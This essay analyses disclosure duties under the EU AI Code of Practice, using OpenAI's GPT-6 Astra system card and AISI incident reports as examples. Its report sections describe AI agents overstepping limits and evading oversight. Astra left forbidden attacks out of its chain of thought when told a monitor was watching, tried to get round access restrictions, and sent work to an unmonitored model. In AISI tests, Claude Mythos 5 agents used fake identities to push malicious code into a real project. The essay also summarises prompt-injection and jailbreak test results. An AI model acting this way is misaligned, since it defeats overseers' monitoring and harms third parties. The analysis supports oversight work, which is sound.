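A narrow reading of Measure 10.2 would seldom require publication. The AI Office can already assess the risk from the full Model Report, so the public seldom needs a copy for that purpose. Measure 10.1, which covers the documents a signatory must keep for the AI Office, has no "if necessary" condition, and the drafters presumably included one in Measure 10.2 for a reason. The recitals also support this reading, because they call for documentation and reporting in proportion to the risk and preserve commercial confidentiality to the extent that EU law requires it. A signatory that took this view would publish only when outsiders had to act on the information, for example to stop an AI agent with access to a bank account from reading untrusted web pages.

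On a wide reading of Measure 10.2, a signatory should normally publish a summary for any model that adds material risk. The measure doesn't specify who must assess the risks, and regulators, independent researchers and business customers all do so. In the recitals, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with companies that build on their models, and of involving civil society and academics in understanding a model's effects. They also accept that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

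The exemption for models that are similarly safe to older ones also supports the wide reading. There would be little need for it if publication were already rare, so the drafters seem to have assumed that signatories would usually publish summaries for other models. This is not conclusive, because drafters sometimes add an exemption only to remove doubt.

The wide reading seems better on whether to publish, at least for a new flagship model. The narrow reading is more persuasive on how much to publish, since the words "insofar as", "summarised" and "high-level" all limit the amount. A signatory that releases a more dangerous model than its last should therefore assume that it must publish a summary, though the summary may be short. The detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a model at the top of a company's risk scale calls for more than one at the bottom.

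The AI Office could settle much of this in guidance, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance. Until it does, a signatory that decides not to publish should record its reasons. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and the AI Office can ask to see those records.

### How OpenAI describes its compliance

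OpenAI was the second leading developer to commit to the Code, after Mistral. It announced on 11 July 2025 that it intended to sign, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the Code and California law.

OpenAI labels its *Frontier Governance Framework* the "publicly available summary" of the Framework it maintains under the Code. The summary is about twenty pages long and covers all four specified risks. OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own thresholds and in places goes further than the law requires.

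The public summary shows two possible gaps in OpenAI's risk tiers. The highest tier for cyber offence, Tier 3, is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold that Astra has reached. Unless the confidential Framework contains a higher tier, OpenAI needs to add one. The summary also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

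Outsiders can raise these points only because OpenAI published the summary. This is some evidence for the wide reading, since it shows how publication can help people outside the AI Office assess a company's approach to risk.

It is less clear which document serves as the public summary of Astra's Model Report. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it records its assessments in a Model Report and "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting, but it does not call the system card the summary that Measure 10.2 requires. OpenAI does describe the safeguards section of Astra's system card as a public summary, but of an internal Safeguards Report. If the card is meant to satisfy Measure 10.2, OpenAI could say so at the beginning and identify the relevant sections.

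OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. In it, the company says it "contributed to and endorsed" the Code. As evidence of its safety work, it cites its testing before release, the system cards it publishes with major releases, the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, its two frameworks, and its work with the American and British testing institutes. It promises to keep strengthening its approach to compliance and argues that rules should stay flexible as the technology advances.

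The statement is a fair outline of OpenAI's practices, but it cannot show that OpenAI complies with the Code. OpenAI does not go through the Code's measures or explain how it decides what is necessary to publish. Much of what it lists began before the Code existed, so it is unclear from the statement what OpenAI changed because of the Code. Business customers who need model documentation under the Act can request it from OpenAI through an online form.

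### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

Readers of a developer's account of its adversarial testing need to know how often attacks succeeded, who carried them out and for how long, which version they attacked, what went wrong and what outsiders found. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers all of these, though in varying detail.

| What a reader needs | Examples from the Astra system card |
|---|---|
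| Attack success rate | 8.5% within 15 attempts in a test of indirect prompt injection, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Testers and time | 29 hours for Astra's first working browser attack, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release; AISI had "limited" time, with no figure in the account of its tests |
| Version tested | SecureBio tested a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards |
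| Failures | Astra tried to get round a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol |
| External findings | Results from AISI, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan |

The 8.5% figure comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks containing hidden instructions meant to make the model steal data, destroy files or spend money. The figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test.

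In a separate post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, which happens to match the figure from Gray Swan's test, but Gray Swan's figure is the chance that a persistent attacker gets through at least once. A customer who saw only "8.5%" could not tell which risk it described.

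The number of attempts also helps explain why OpenAI's own prompt injection result looks so much better than Gray Swan's. At OpenAI's resistance rate of 99.79%, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). That is still lower than Gray Swan's 8.5%, and the two sets of attacks differ, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

Developers can also report how hard they searched for weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different requests. To interpret this figure, readers would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still worked on the day of release.

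The external results in the Astra card are more useful because they include findings unfavourable to OpenAI. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol. This matters for safety because a monitor cannot read reasoning that the model never writes down. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also said that it had not finished testing Astra as an agent and was making no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

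Publishing several testers' results together can keep one reassuring result from misleading readers. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with up to 64 copies of the model helping. Astra broke into the official release of the browser and took control of the hardened operating system. The results may differ because of the targets, the effort or both, so readers also need to know the test conditions.

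### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI explains several of its omissions in the Astra system card. It leaves out the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, their configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still be vulnerable. For the same reason, it does not identify the software in a test of 22 security flaws, all but one of which were previously unknown. It withholds three detailed biological attack scenarios that could help an attacker, though it shared them with selected outsiders for comment. It also keeps parts of its Safeguards Report internal because attackers could use them.

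Only the last of these clearly falls under Measure 10.2's first ground for removals, which concerns the effectiveness of safety and security measures. The others mainly protect other companies' software or the public. A signatory can still justify those removals, because the Code calls only for high-level descriptions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate risk. Publishing instructions for attacking an unpatched browser would increase the risk.

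Reasons for withholding a detail can stop applying over time. An AI developer can usually name a flawed software product once its maker has fixed the flaw and users have had time to install the update, but a method for making a pathogen may remain dangerous indefinitely. Developers should therefore record when they will reconsider each omission. Otherwise, they may withhold a harmless detail for years because nobody reviewed the decision.

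Developers also have good reason to keep test questions private. If the questions appear online, later models may learn the answers in training, and the test will no longer measure their ability. Measure 10.2 does not list protecting test questions as a ground for removal, but developers can leave the questions out of a high-level description and still explain what a test measures, how they scored it and how well people do on it.

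Developers should separately consider other people's confidential information, such as a test owned by an evaluator or a user's medical history in a real conversation. They can usually publish the result without disclosing either. They should not use an evaluator's confidentiality agreement to hide the evaluator's conclusions, which the evaluator may want to publish.

### Four sample results

Parts of the same result often call for different decisions. For example, it may be safe to publish a model's score but not the answer that was scored.

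| Result | Publish | Summarise or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The overall rate, number of attempts, type of attack and safeguards in place | Withhold a breakdown that points to a weakness the developer has not fixed |
| A jailbreak's wording | The kind of harm it enabled and whether the developer has fixed it | Summarise the technique and withhold the wording |
| Biology score | The score, the threshold and the human baseline | Withhold dangerous questions and answers |
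| A tester's criticism | The criticism, in words the tester has approved | Withhold only details that would help an attacker |

The developer should clearly publish Gray Swan's attack success rate for Astra. Attackers can't learn what to write from the figure, and a business needs it to decide whether an agent should be allowed to make payments after reading emails from strangers. A high rate might encourage attackers to keep trying, but they can already discover by trying that attacks often succeed. A detailed breakdown by where the attacks were hidden is riskier to publish. If 40% of attacks hidden in calendar invitations succeeded and almost no others did, attackers could use the breakdown to decide where to concentrate. The developer should fix that weakness before publishing the breakdown, or warn affected customers privately if the fix will take time.

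A developer should generally keep a jailbreak's wording private while the jailbreak still works, because anyone can copy it. The developer could write that a tester used a fictional frame over several turns to get restricted advice on malware, and that the attack no longer works. It should be cautious about publishing the wording even after a fix, since a small variation might still work, or the same prompt might work on another company's model. It can include the full wording in its Model Report to the AI Office, because that report is confidential.

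Some test prompts are harmless enough to publish. OpenAI published the exact sentence it used to tell Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. With that sentence in the prompt, Astra often left its attack on a forbidden target out of its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. The sentence gives attackers little help, because a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. For a riskier example, in which Astra followed instructions to send work to an unmonitored model, OpenAI published a shortened and redacted excerpt.

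A biology score is also usually safe to publish, but it means little without a comparison. The 31% threshold for the virology troubleshooting test, for example, is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. When there is no obvious threshold, the developer should disclose how it chose one. For a new test that involves predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, OpenAI said setting a threshold was difficult. It chose 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.42. A reader who thinks the threshold is too high can use these figures to argue for a lower one.

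Withholding a high score would keep customers, researchers and other governments from judging whether the safeguards are strong enough. Publishing it might tell a would-be attacker which model to use, but a determined attacker could test the model anyway. This argument doesn't apply to the model's answers. SecureBio tested whether a helpful-only version of Astra could devise ways to evade screening. One response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both of the test's criteria, although its experts questioned how efficient and reliable the plan would be. OpenAI was right to publish the score, the finding and the doubts, but not the plan.

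A tester's criticism is usually the most embarrassing result and one of the most useful. AISI's comment that it had limited time should be public because it affects how much weight AISI's other findings deserve. The developer may add a reply but should not rewrite the criticism or move it to a footnote. Measure 10.2 doesn't expressly require a public summary to include external findings, but a summary that reported a tester's favourable result and omitted its reservations would mislead readers about the risk.

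AISI also made a criticism that could help attackers. In its tests, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An attacker might conclude that a monitor that reads only those summaries would miss a lot. But customers may rely on such monitors, and they can't protect themselves unless they know about the gap. OpenAI's decision to publish the finding seems right, because defenders gain the most from it and it doesn't show how to make the summaries disappear.

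### Where US state laws require more

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, leaves a developer less choice about whether to publish. According to TensorFeed, a secondary source, a developer must publish a report before deploying a model. The report covers the model's uses, modalities (such as text or images) and restrictions, summarizes the catastrophic risk assessment, and describes the role of third-party evaluators. The developer must also publish its safety framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer should check these points against the statute before relying on them.

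California therefore appears to require more publication than the EU in two respects. First, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment whether or not it considers this necessary. Second, the report must cover the role of outside evaluators, which the Code requires in the confidential Model Report but not expressly in the public summary. A developer that published only the minimum EU summary could meet its commitment under the Code without meeting California's requirements.

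The EU rules cover a wider range of risks than California's law, which is about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework gives as examples of these a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Code also applies to slower and less visible harms, such as manipulation that gradually distorts an election. For a company subject to both, California law largely settles whether it must publish something about catastrophic risks, but the company still has to decide under Measure 10.2 what to publish about the other risks.

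A company can use one governance framework for both the EU and California, as OpenAI does, but it should keep its reports on individual models separate. OpenAI writes that California law refers to the Model Report as a "Transparency Report". This is confusing if taken literally, because the AI Office receives the Model Report in confidence, while the California report is public. Both reports can draw on the same assessment, and their conclusions should match, because it would be hard for a company to defend rating a risk low in the public report and high in the Model Report.

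New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are also relevant to what a developer writes. SB 315 covers audits, which matter for how a developer words its public framework because an outside auditor could compare the company's promises with its records. Under the Code, a signatory assesses its own compliance with its Framework at least once a year, and Measure 10.2 does not require it to publish the result.

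That comparison works only if the promises are specific. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, so an auditor could hardly find that it had broken this promise. If OpenAI instead promised to have outsiders test every model that reached a new risk tier, an auditor could check each release. Audits may therefore lead companies to make vaguer promises, unless the law or the auditor's standards specify what a framework must commit them to.

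## Timing the tests, the report and the publication

A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day it places the model on the market, but the Code sets no date for the public summary. A company could send the AI Office its full report and release the model in March, then publish the summary in July, and still meet the Code's deadlines. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to publish its report by the time it deploys the model.

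### The deadlines before release

The first deadline can fall months before release, because under *Article 52* of the AI Act a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the compute threshold. If a company decided on 5 October 2026 to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, it would have to notify the Commission by 19 October, even if training did not start until November.

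A signatory must then confirm its Framework, which means getting every approval its own rules require, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. A company that notified the Commission on 19 October would normally have until 16 November. The deadline is earlier only if the company notifies less than six weeks before release, for instance because extra training late in development pushed the model over the threshold. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it.

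Two parts of the Framework affect the rest of the timetable. The signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have already reached, which gives the AI Office some warning. It must also set the points during development that will trigger quick checks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests checks each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It also suggests checks before the company gives the model to new teams or uses it to run significant internal operations.

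### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory plans to release a new flagship model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. Ignoring public holidays, these are the latest dates that fit the Code's deadlines and its examples of adequate time.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Open a public call for external evaluators | Example of 20 business days |
| 29 January | Close the call | Same example |
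| 1 February | Begin the tests | Example of at least 20 business days |
| 15 February | Confirm the Framework, if the four-week deadline has not already passed | Deadline |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office access to a Framework confirmed on 15 February | Deadline |
| 26 February | Finish the tests | Example of at least 20 business days |
| 1 March | Release the model, with the risk assessment complete and the Model Report at the AI Office | Deadline |
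| 22 March | Deliver a delayed Model Report | Deadline, if the AI Office accepts the delay |
| No date | Publish the summary | None |

The January dates and the start of testing come from examples in the Code, so a company with standing contracts could skip the public call. A company that has not signed the Code has only one duty with a deadline before release, the notification under Article 52.

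In this calendar, the call closes on a Friday and the tests begin the following Monday, which leaves no time to choose evaluators, sign contracts or check the security of their computers. The tests end on the Friday before release, so the company would have only a weekend to decide whether the risks were acceptable and finish the Model Report. It would do better to start the call and the tests four weeks earlier, on 7 December and 4 January respectively. However, developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the evaluators might test a version that differs from the final one. To address this, the company could repeat a smaller set of tests in February.

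The extension to 22 March applies only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, what would undo that conclusion and how it decided to release the model. It also covers anything about the model that changes the wider picture of systemic risk. It need not include the test results, the sample answers or the external evaluators' reports, so for three weeks the AI Office may have the signatory's conclusion without most of the evidence.

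Samwald and colleagues do not explain how or when a signatory learns whether the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. A company that expects to need the extension should therefore ask the Office well before release. Commitment 7 refers to creating the Model Report before the model goes on the market, but the extension covers only giving the report to the AI Office. On a strict reading, the company should have a complete report on 1 March and may use the extra time only to check and deliver it. But an interim report would serve little purpose if the full one already existed, so the drafters probably meant to allow time for writing too.

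### A serious problem in the last week

Suppose that on Wednesday 24 February an external evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets the model to plan a working attack on a power grid. If the company can no longer consider the cyber risk acceptable, it cannot release the model as planned. Under Measure 4.2, it must first add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so it might not have to repeat its tests for harmful manipulation.

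How long the release is delayed depends mostly on the retest. If the company finishes its fix on Friday 5 March and begins retesting the next Monday, the dates change as follows.

| | Original plan | Retest of 10 business days | Retest of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest ends | – | 19 March | 2 April |
| Release, with Model Report due | 1 March | 22 March | 5 April |
| Latest date for a delayed report | 22 March | 12 April | 26 April |

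The shorter retest is easier to defend if the fix is narrow, such as a new filter, and the evaluators can reuse their existing tests. If the company retrained the model, the model's behaviour might have changed in other areas too, and two weeks would seem short.

The delay does not affect the notification or the original Framework. But if the evaluator finds that the model has reached the top cyber tier, the company must add a higher tier and give the AI Office the updated Framework within five business days of confirming the update. It is unclear whether this change would restart the two-week wait before release.

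The Code doesn't allow a company to release the model on 1 March and finish its tests during the extension, because the extension applies to the report and not to the risk assessment. The company would also have to justify the risk in its interim report, which it could not honestly do while the jailbreak still worked.

The developer could consider a narrower release instead, for example one without the tools that made the attack possible, or one limited to vetted customers. It would still have to reassess the risk of that release first. It might also have to restrict what its own staff do with the model, since Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it.

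### When to publish the summary

The best argument for publishing the summary on the day of release is that it is meant to help people assess and mitigate systemic risk. They need any warning about a model as soon as attackers can use it, which may be months before it is convenient to publish.

On the other hand, Samwald and colleagues set deadlines in business days for documents that go to the AI Office and could easily have set one for publication. A company also can't finalise a summary of a report it hasn't finished. A delay until 22 March therefore seems defensible if the full Model Report is late for a good reason. A delay of several months for a flagship model would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the measure, but the AI Office could not cite a missed deadline and would have to argue about what was "necessary".

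A signatory can avoid that argument by publishing a short summary of its interim report's conclusions at release and adding to it once the full report is ready. The AI Office could also end the uncertainty by stating in guidance that a summary, where necessary, is due at release.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Three releases in 2025 show why timing matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, describing the release as experimental and saying that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after people began using the model, and critics complained that it contained little about the safety tests.

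OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. It said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and presented it as one of the strongest models in the world, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but this did not explain why it had not published the results. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

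All three releases came before 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for model providers began to apply. If the Code had applied, and the models had carried systemic risk and been available in the EU, the companies' explanations would have had different effects.

Google's explanation would not have helped it with the AI Office. Releasing a model free of charge, under any label, can still count as placing it on the market, so the Model Report would have been due on 25 March, or by 15 April with the extension. OpenAI's explanation might have worked better. If GPT-4.1 was similarly safe to an earlier model, OpenAI would not have needed to publish a summary, but it would have had to show in a Model Report how GPT-4.1 met the criteria for being similarly safe. Under the Code, the AI Office can therefore check a claim that a model is not at the frontier.

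xAI could hardly have claimed the exemption for its new flagship. Its Model Report would have been due on 9 July, or by 30 July with the extension. Yet the public card of 20 August would not have missed any date in the Code, so even under the current rules the public might wait just as long.

### The gap between release and publication in 2026

For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the delay between release and publication of test results depends on which release one counts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results, including a large jump in cyber capability, before any general release. By that measure there was no delay. But selected organisations had access to the preview, and Anthropic's staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its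 development.

Results published promptly on release day can therefore still appear long after a developer starts using the model internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary last updated in May 2026, gives several examples. Anthropic deployed snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally throughout the late stages of its training and used versions of Opus 4.7 well before release. OpenAI also used a version of GPT-5.5 internally before it was final. According to a METR report covering February and March 2026, the companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones. That figure measures a lead in capability, not a particular model's age, but it gives a rough idea of how long outsiders wait for information about the frontier. The wait can be longer, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before releasing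 it.

A fair comparison of models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini would need four dates for each: the first internal use, the first outside customer, the general release and the first publication of the system card. The date on a card's cover is not enough, because a developer can post or revise the card after that date. Without all four dates, nobody can measure the 2026 gaps consistently or tell whether companies have become faster since 2025. Developers could easily print these dates at the start of each system card.

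Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If the list included the date each model reached the market and a link to its public summary, anyone could calculate the delay between release and publication.

### Previews and staged releases

Releasing a preview can bring forward the deadlines for the tests, the report and the publication, because it may count as placing the model on the market. None of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as the law firm Freshfields lists them, depends on whether the provider considers the product finished.

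If the company in the example gave ten European businesses a preview on 1 February, it would place the model on the market that day. It would have to confirm its Framework by 18 January and deliver the Model Report by 1 February, or by 22 February with the extension. To allow 20 business days for testing, the company would have to start testing by 4 January and open a call for evaluators by 7 December. The general release on 1 March would not extend the deadline for the first report.

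Giving only evaluators access to a model probably doesn't have this effect. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an evaluator who attacks a model to find its weaknesses is testing it. A customer who builds a product during a "beta test" is harder to fit into that exclusion, even if the developer collects feedback.

A staged release can also be safer. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include expanding access gradually as the provider learns from monitoring, and withholding the weights of a model that the provider plans to make downloadable later. Withholding the weights matters because the provider cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them, although it can close an API.

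For each stage, the company should decide in advance what it will check before moving to the next. It might start with 100 vetted businesses and open the model to everyone only if it finds no successful attack of a certain severity in four weeks of monitoring. It should also publish its summary at the first stage. Otherwise, customers might use the model for months without a summary while the company waits for a "full" release that may never happen.

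### Internal use before release

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, including to write code for the next model. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in its successor. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Pistillo considers two ways to bring such a model within the Act. One is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. He has doubts about this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

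He finds the other argument more persuasive. Under the Act, a company that supplies an AI system for its own use in the EU puts that system into service. Under Recital 97, the company's own model inside that system then counts as placed on the market. A model needs software, tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so most internally deployed models will be part of a system. On this argument, few internal models would remain outside the Act.

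The main obstacle to applying the Act to internal deployment is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment unless this exemption applies. A system that also handles customer support or legal work would not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose. But if a system is used only to improve the next model, the developer might call that scientific research while a regulator might call it product development. That dispute could determine whether the Act covers the internal uses that worry safety researchers most.

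Where the system is used also matters. If engineers in Dublin used it, the company would have put it into service in the EU, but this is less clear if only its staff in San Francisco used it.

If Pistillo's second argument is right, the calendar could start much earlier. Suppose that on 4 January the company in the example gave its Dublin staff a coding assistant built on the new model. The model would count as placed on the market that day, eight weeks before its public release, and the Model Report would be due then too. Few companies seem likely to plan for this unless the AI Office or a court tells them to.

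The Code already covers some internal use without settling whether the Act treats that use as placing a model on the market. Signatories agree that, even before release, they will continue developing or using a model only if the risk is acceptable. However, the AI Office may not receive the Model Report's description of how they have used the model until the model is released, after months of internal use. If a signatory never releases the model, and its internal use does not count as placing it on the market, there may be no Model Report at all.

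### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify which details of internal use belong in a Model Report. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They include models that are also on sale, because a public model with special access inside the company can pose the same risks.

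They propose questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and pick out four whose answers they think would be very useful to outsiders and place little burden on the company. The Model Report only partly covers these.

| Question about internal models | What the Code requires in the Model Report |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond? | A description of its safeguards, but no express list of behaviours and responses |
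| How do their capabilities differ from those of public models? | How the versions in use differ in risks and safeguards, and how future models may differ in capabilities |
| Which safeguards apply to them? | All safeguards for the model in the report, with their limitations |
| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Nothing specific |

The last question may be the most informative, because if a model writes most of a company's training code and people review only 5% of the changes, a flaw the model introduces could easily reach the next model. Besides the percentage, the company should explain how it chooses what to review, since reviewing the riskiest 5% carefully may be better than skimming everything.

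Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal use of models whenever it changes significantly, and otherwise every 90 days. This schedule suits internal use better than reporting at release, because a company can give an internal model new tools or wider access at any time. They consider two formats. A section in the system card would be convenient but could miss uses unconnected with the model being released. A separate periodic report would cover those uses but would be another document to maintain. They prefer regular reports, with a general version for the public and sensitive details for regulators or trusted evaluators.

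A company might object that this would reveal its research plans to competitors or help someone evade its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues answer that the company can publish summaries and share the rest in confidence, which deals with most of the problem. They concede that confidentiality won't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads. They did not study how much staff time the reports would take.

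Verification is harder because outsiders can't see the models or how staff use them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement would remain on record, but that seems optimistic given how little outsiders can check. Direct access can reveal more than a report. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to cover several companies.

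Some developers have begun to set their own checks before internal use. Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before making the model widely available to staff. The Code allows lighter tests at this stage, so a one-day test is not necessarily a breach. But it is much shorter than the 20 business days described in the Code as appropriate for most tests in a full assessment, and a problem that takes a week to find would reach the company's own systems before it was found.

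## Outside testing, updates and incident reports after release

A signatory's duties continue after it releases a model, because customers and attackers will use the model in ways its testers did not foresee. The signatory must monitor the model, let independent evaluators test it, keep the Model Report up to date and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### Free access for independent evaluators

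Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gathers information after release to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether it needs to update the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of how to do this, including bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums and known malware. The signatory has some choice among these methods, but it can't use them to replace outside testing. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to:

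- the most capable version on the market
- that version's chain of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and its chain of thought

An evaluator with access only to the public product can measure how often its safeguards fail, but not how much harm the model could do when they fail.

A signatory can release a model without external testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. Measure 3.5 has no such exemption, and it doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate. Free access means only that evaluators don't pay to use the model, so they may still have to fund their own staff.

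Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications from evaluators. The word "applications" suggests that evaluators can apply without an invitation, so a private list of invited experts would probably not be enough. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, for example, would help the company meet this measure only if OpenAI published its criteria for choosing members and gave independent members the required access. The criteria can be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards because it is the most dangerous to share.

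Outsiders can check this commitment by looking for the selection criteria on a company's website, whereas they normally cannot tell whether the company has sent the AI Office a Model Report. The Code does not require signatories to list their criteria in one place, so a researcher who wants to test several models has to search company by company. The Commission could fix this by adding links to each company's criteria to its list of signatories.

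### When testers can publish

A signatory may use evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risk, and must not train its models on their prompts or the model's answers without express permission. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing their findings. It could not sue them or close their accounts, for example, as long as they:

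- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not intentionally misuse sensitive or confidential user data, and if they come across any, collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone, although agreed disclosure deadlines do not count as threats
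- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

The last condition could make the promise worthless if signatories could write any procedure they liked, so the Code requires the procedure to state that the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. If an evaluator reported a jailbreak on Monday 8 March 2027, the signatory could normally delay publication until 19 April, ignoring public holidays.

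The Code allows a longer delay if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. It doesn't specify who decides this or how long the delay can last. A signatory might use the exception to keep a jailbreak's wording private until it finds a fix, but could rarely justify hiding that the jailbreak exists.

The protection covers independent external evaluators, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak in the public product may not qualify. It also does not expressly stop a signatory from rejecting a critic's next application. Evaluators should ask for the same promises in their access agreements, because they may not be able to enforce the Code themselves.

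### The UK institute's findings on Claude Mythos 5

In August 2026, AISI published findings that reflected badly on two developers and on AISI itself. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Even so, its access was similar to what Measure 3.5 requires for model versions with few safeguards.

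According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute asked seven models to break into simulated networks and find protected data. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

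| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour occurred in about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but these figures are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. The agents had not been told how they could use the internet. AISI warned that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

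AISI detected the activity on 28 July and published its report on 4 August, much sooner than the 30 business days for which a signatory can delay an evaluator. By then it had told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. AISI's test put outsiders at risk, but AISI would probably have kept the Code's protection from retaliation, because the condition on public safety covers only intentional acts.

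OpenAI (2026) replied the same day, having heard from AISI only the day before. It described Sol's two actions and stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. It promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident notification.

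Anthropic and AISI each published a detailed analysis on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

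If better training explains the improvement, a signatory can cite the improvement in its Model Report as evidence that the newer model is safer. If the models instead recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in real use, and the signatory would need other evidence.

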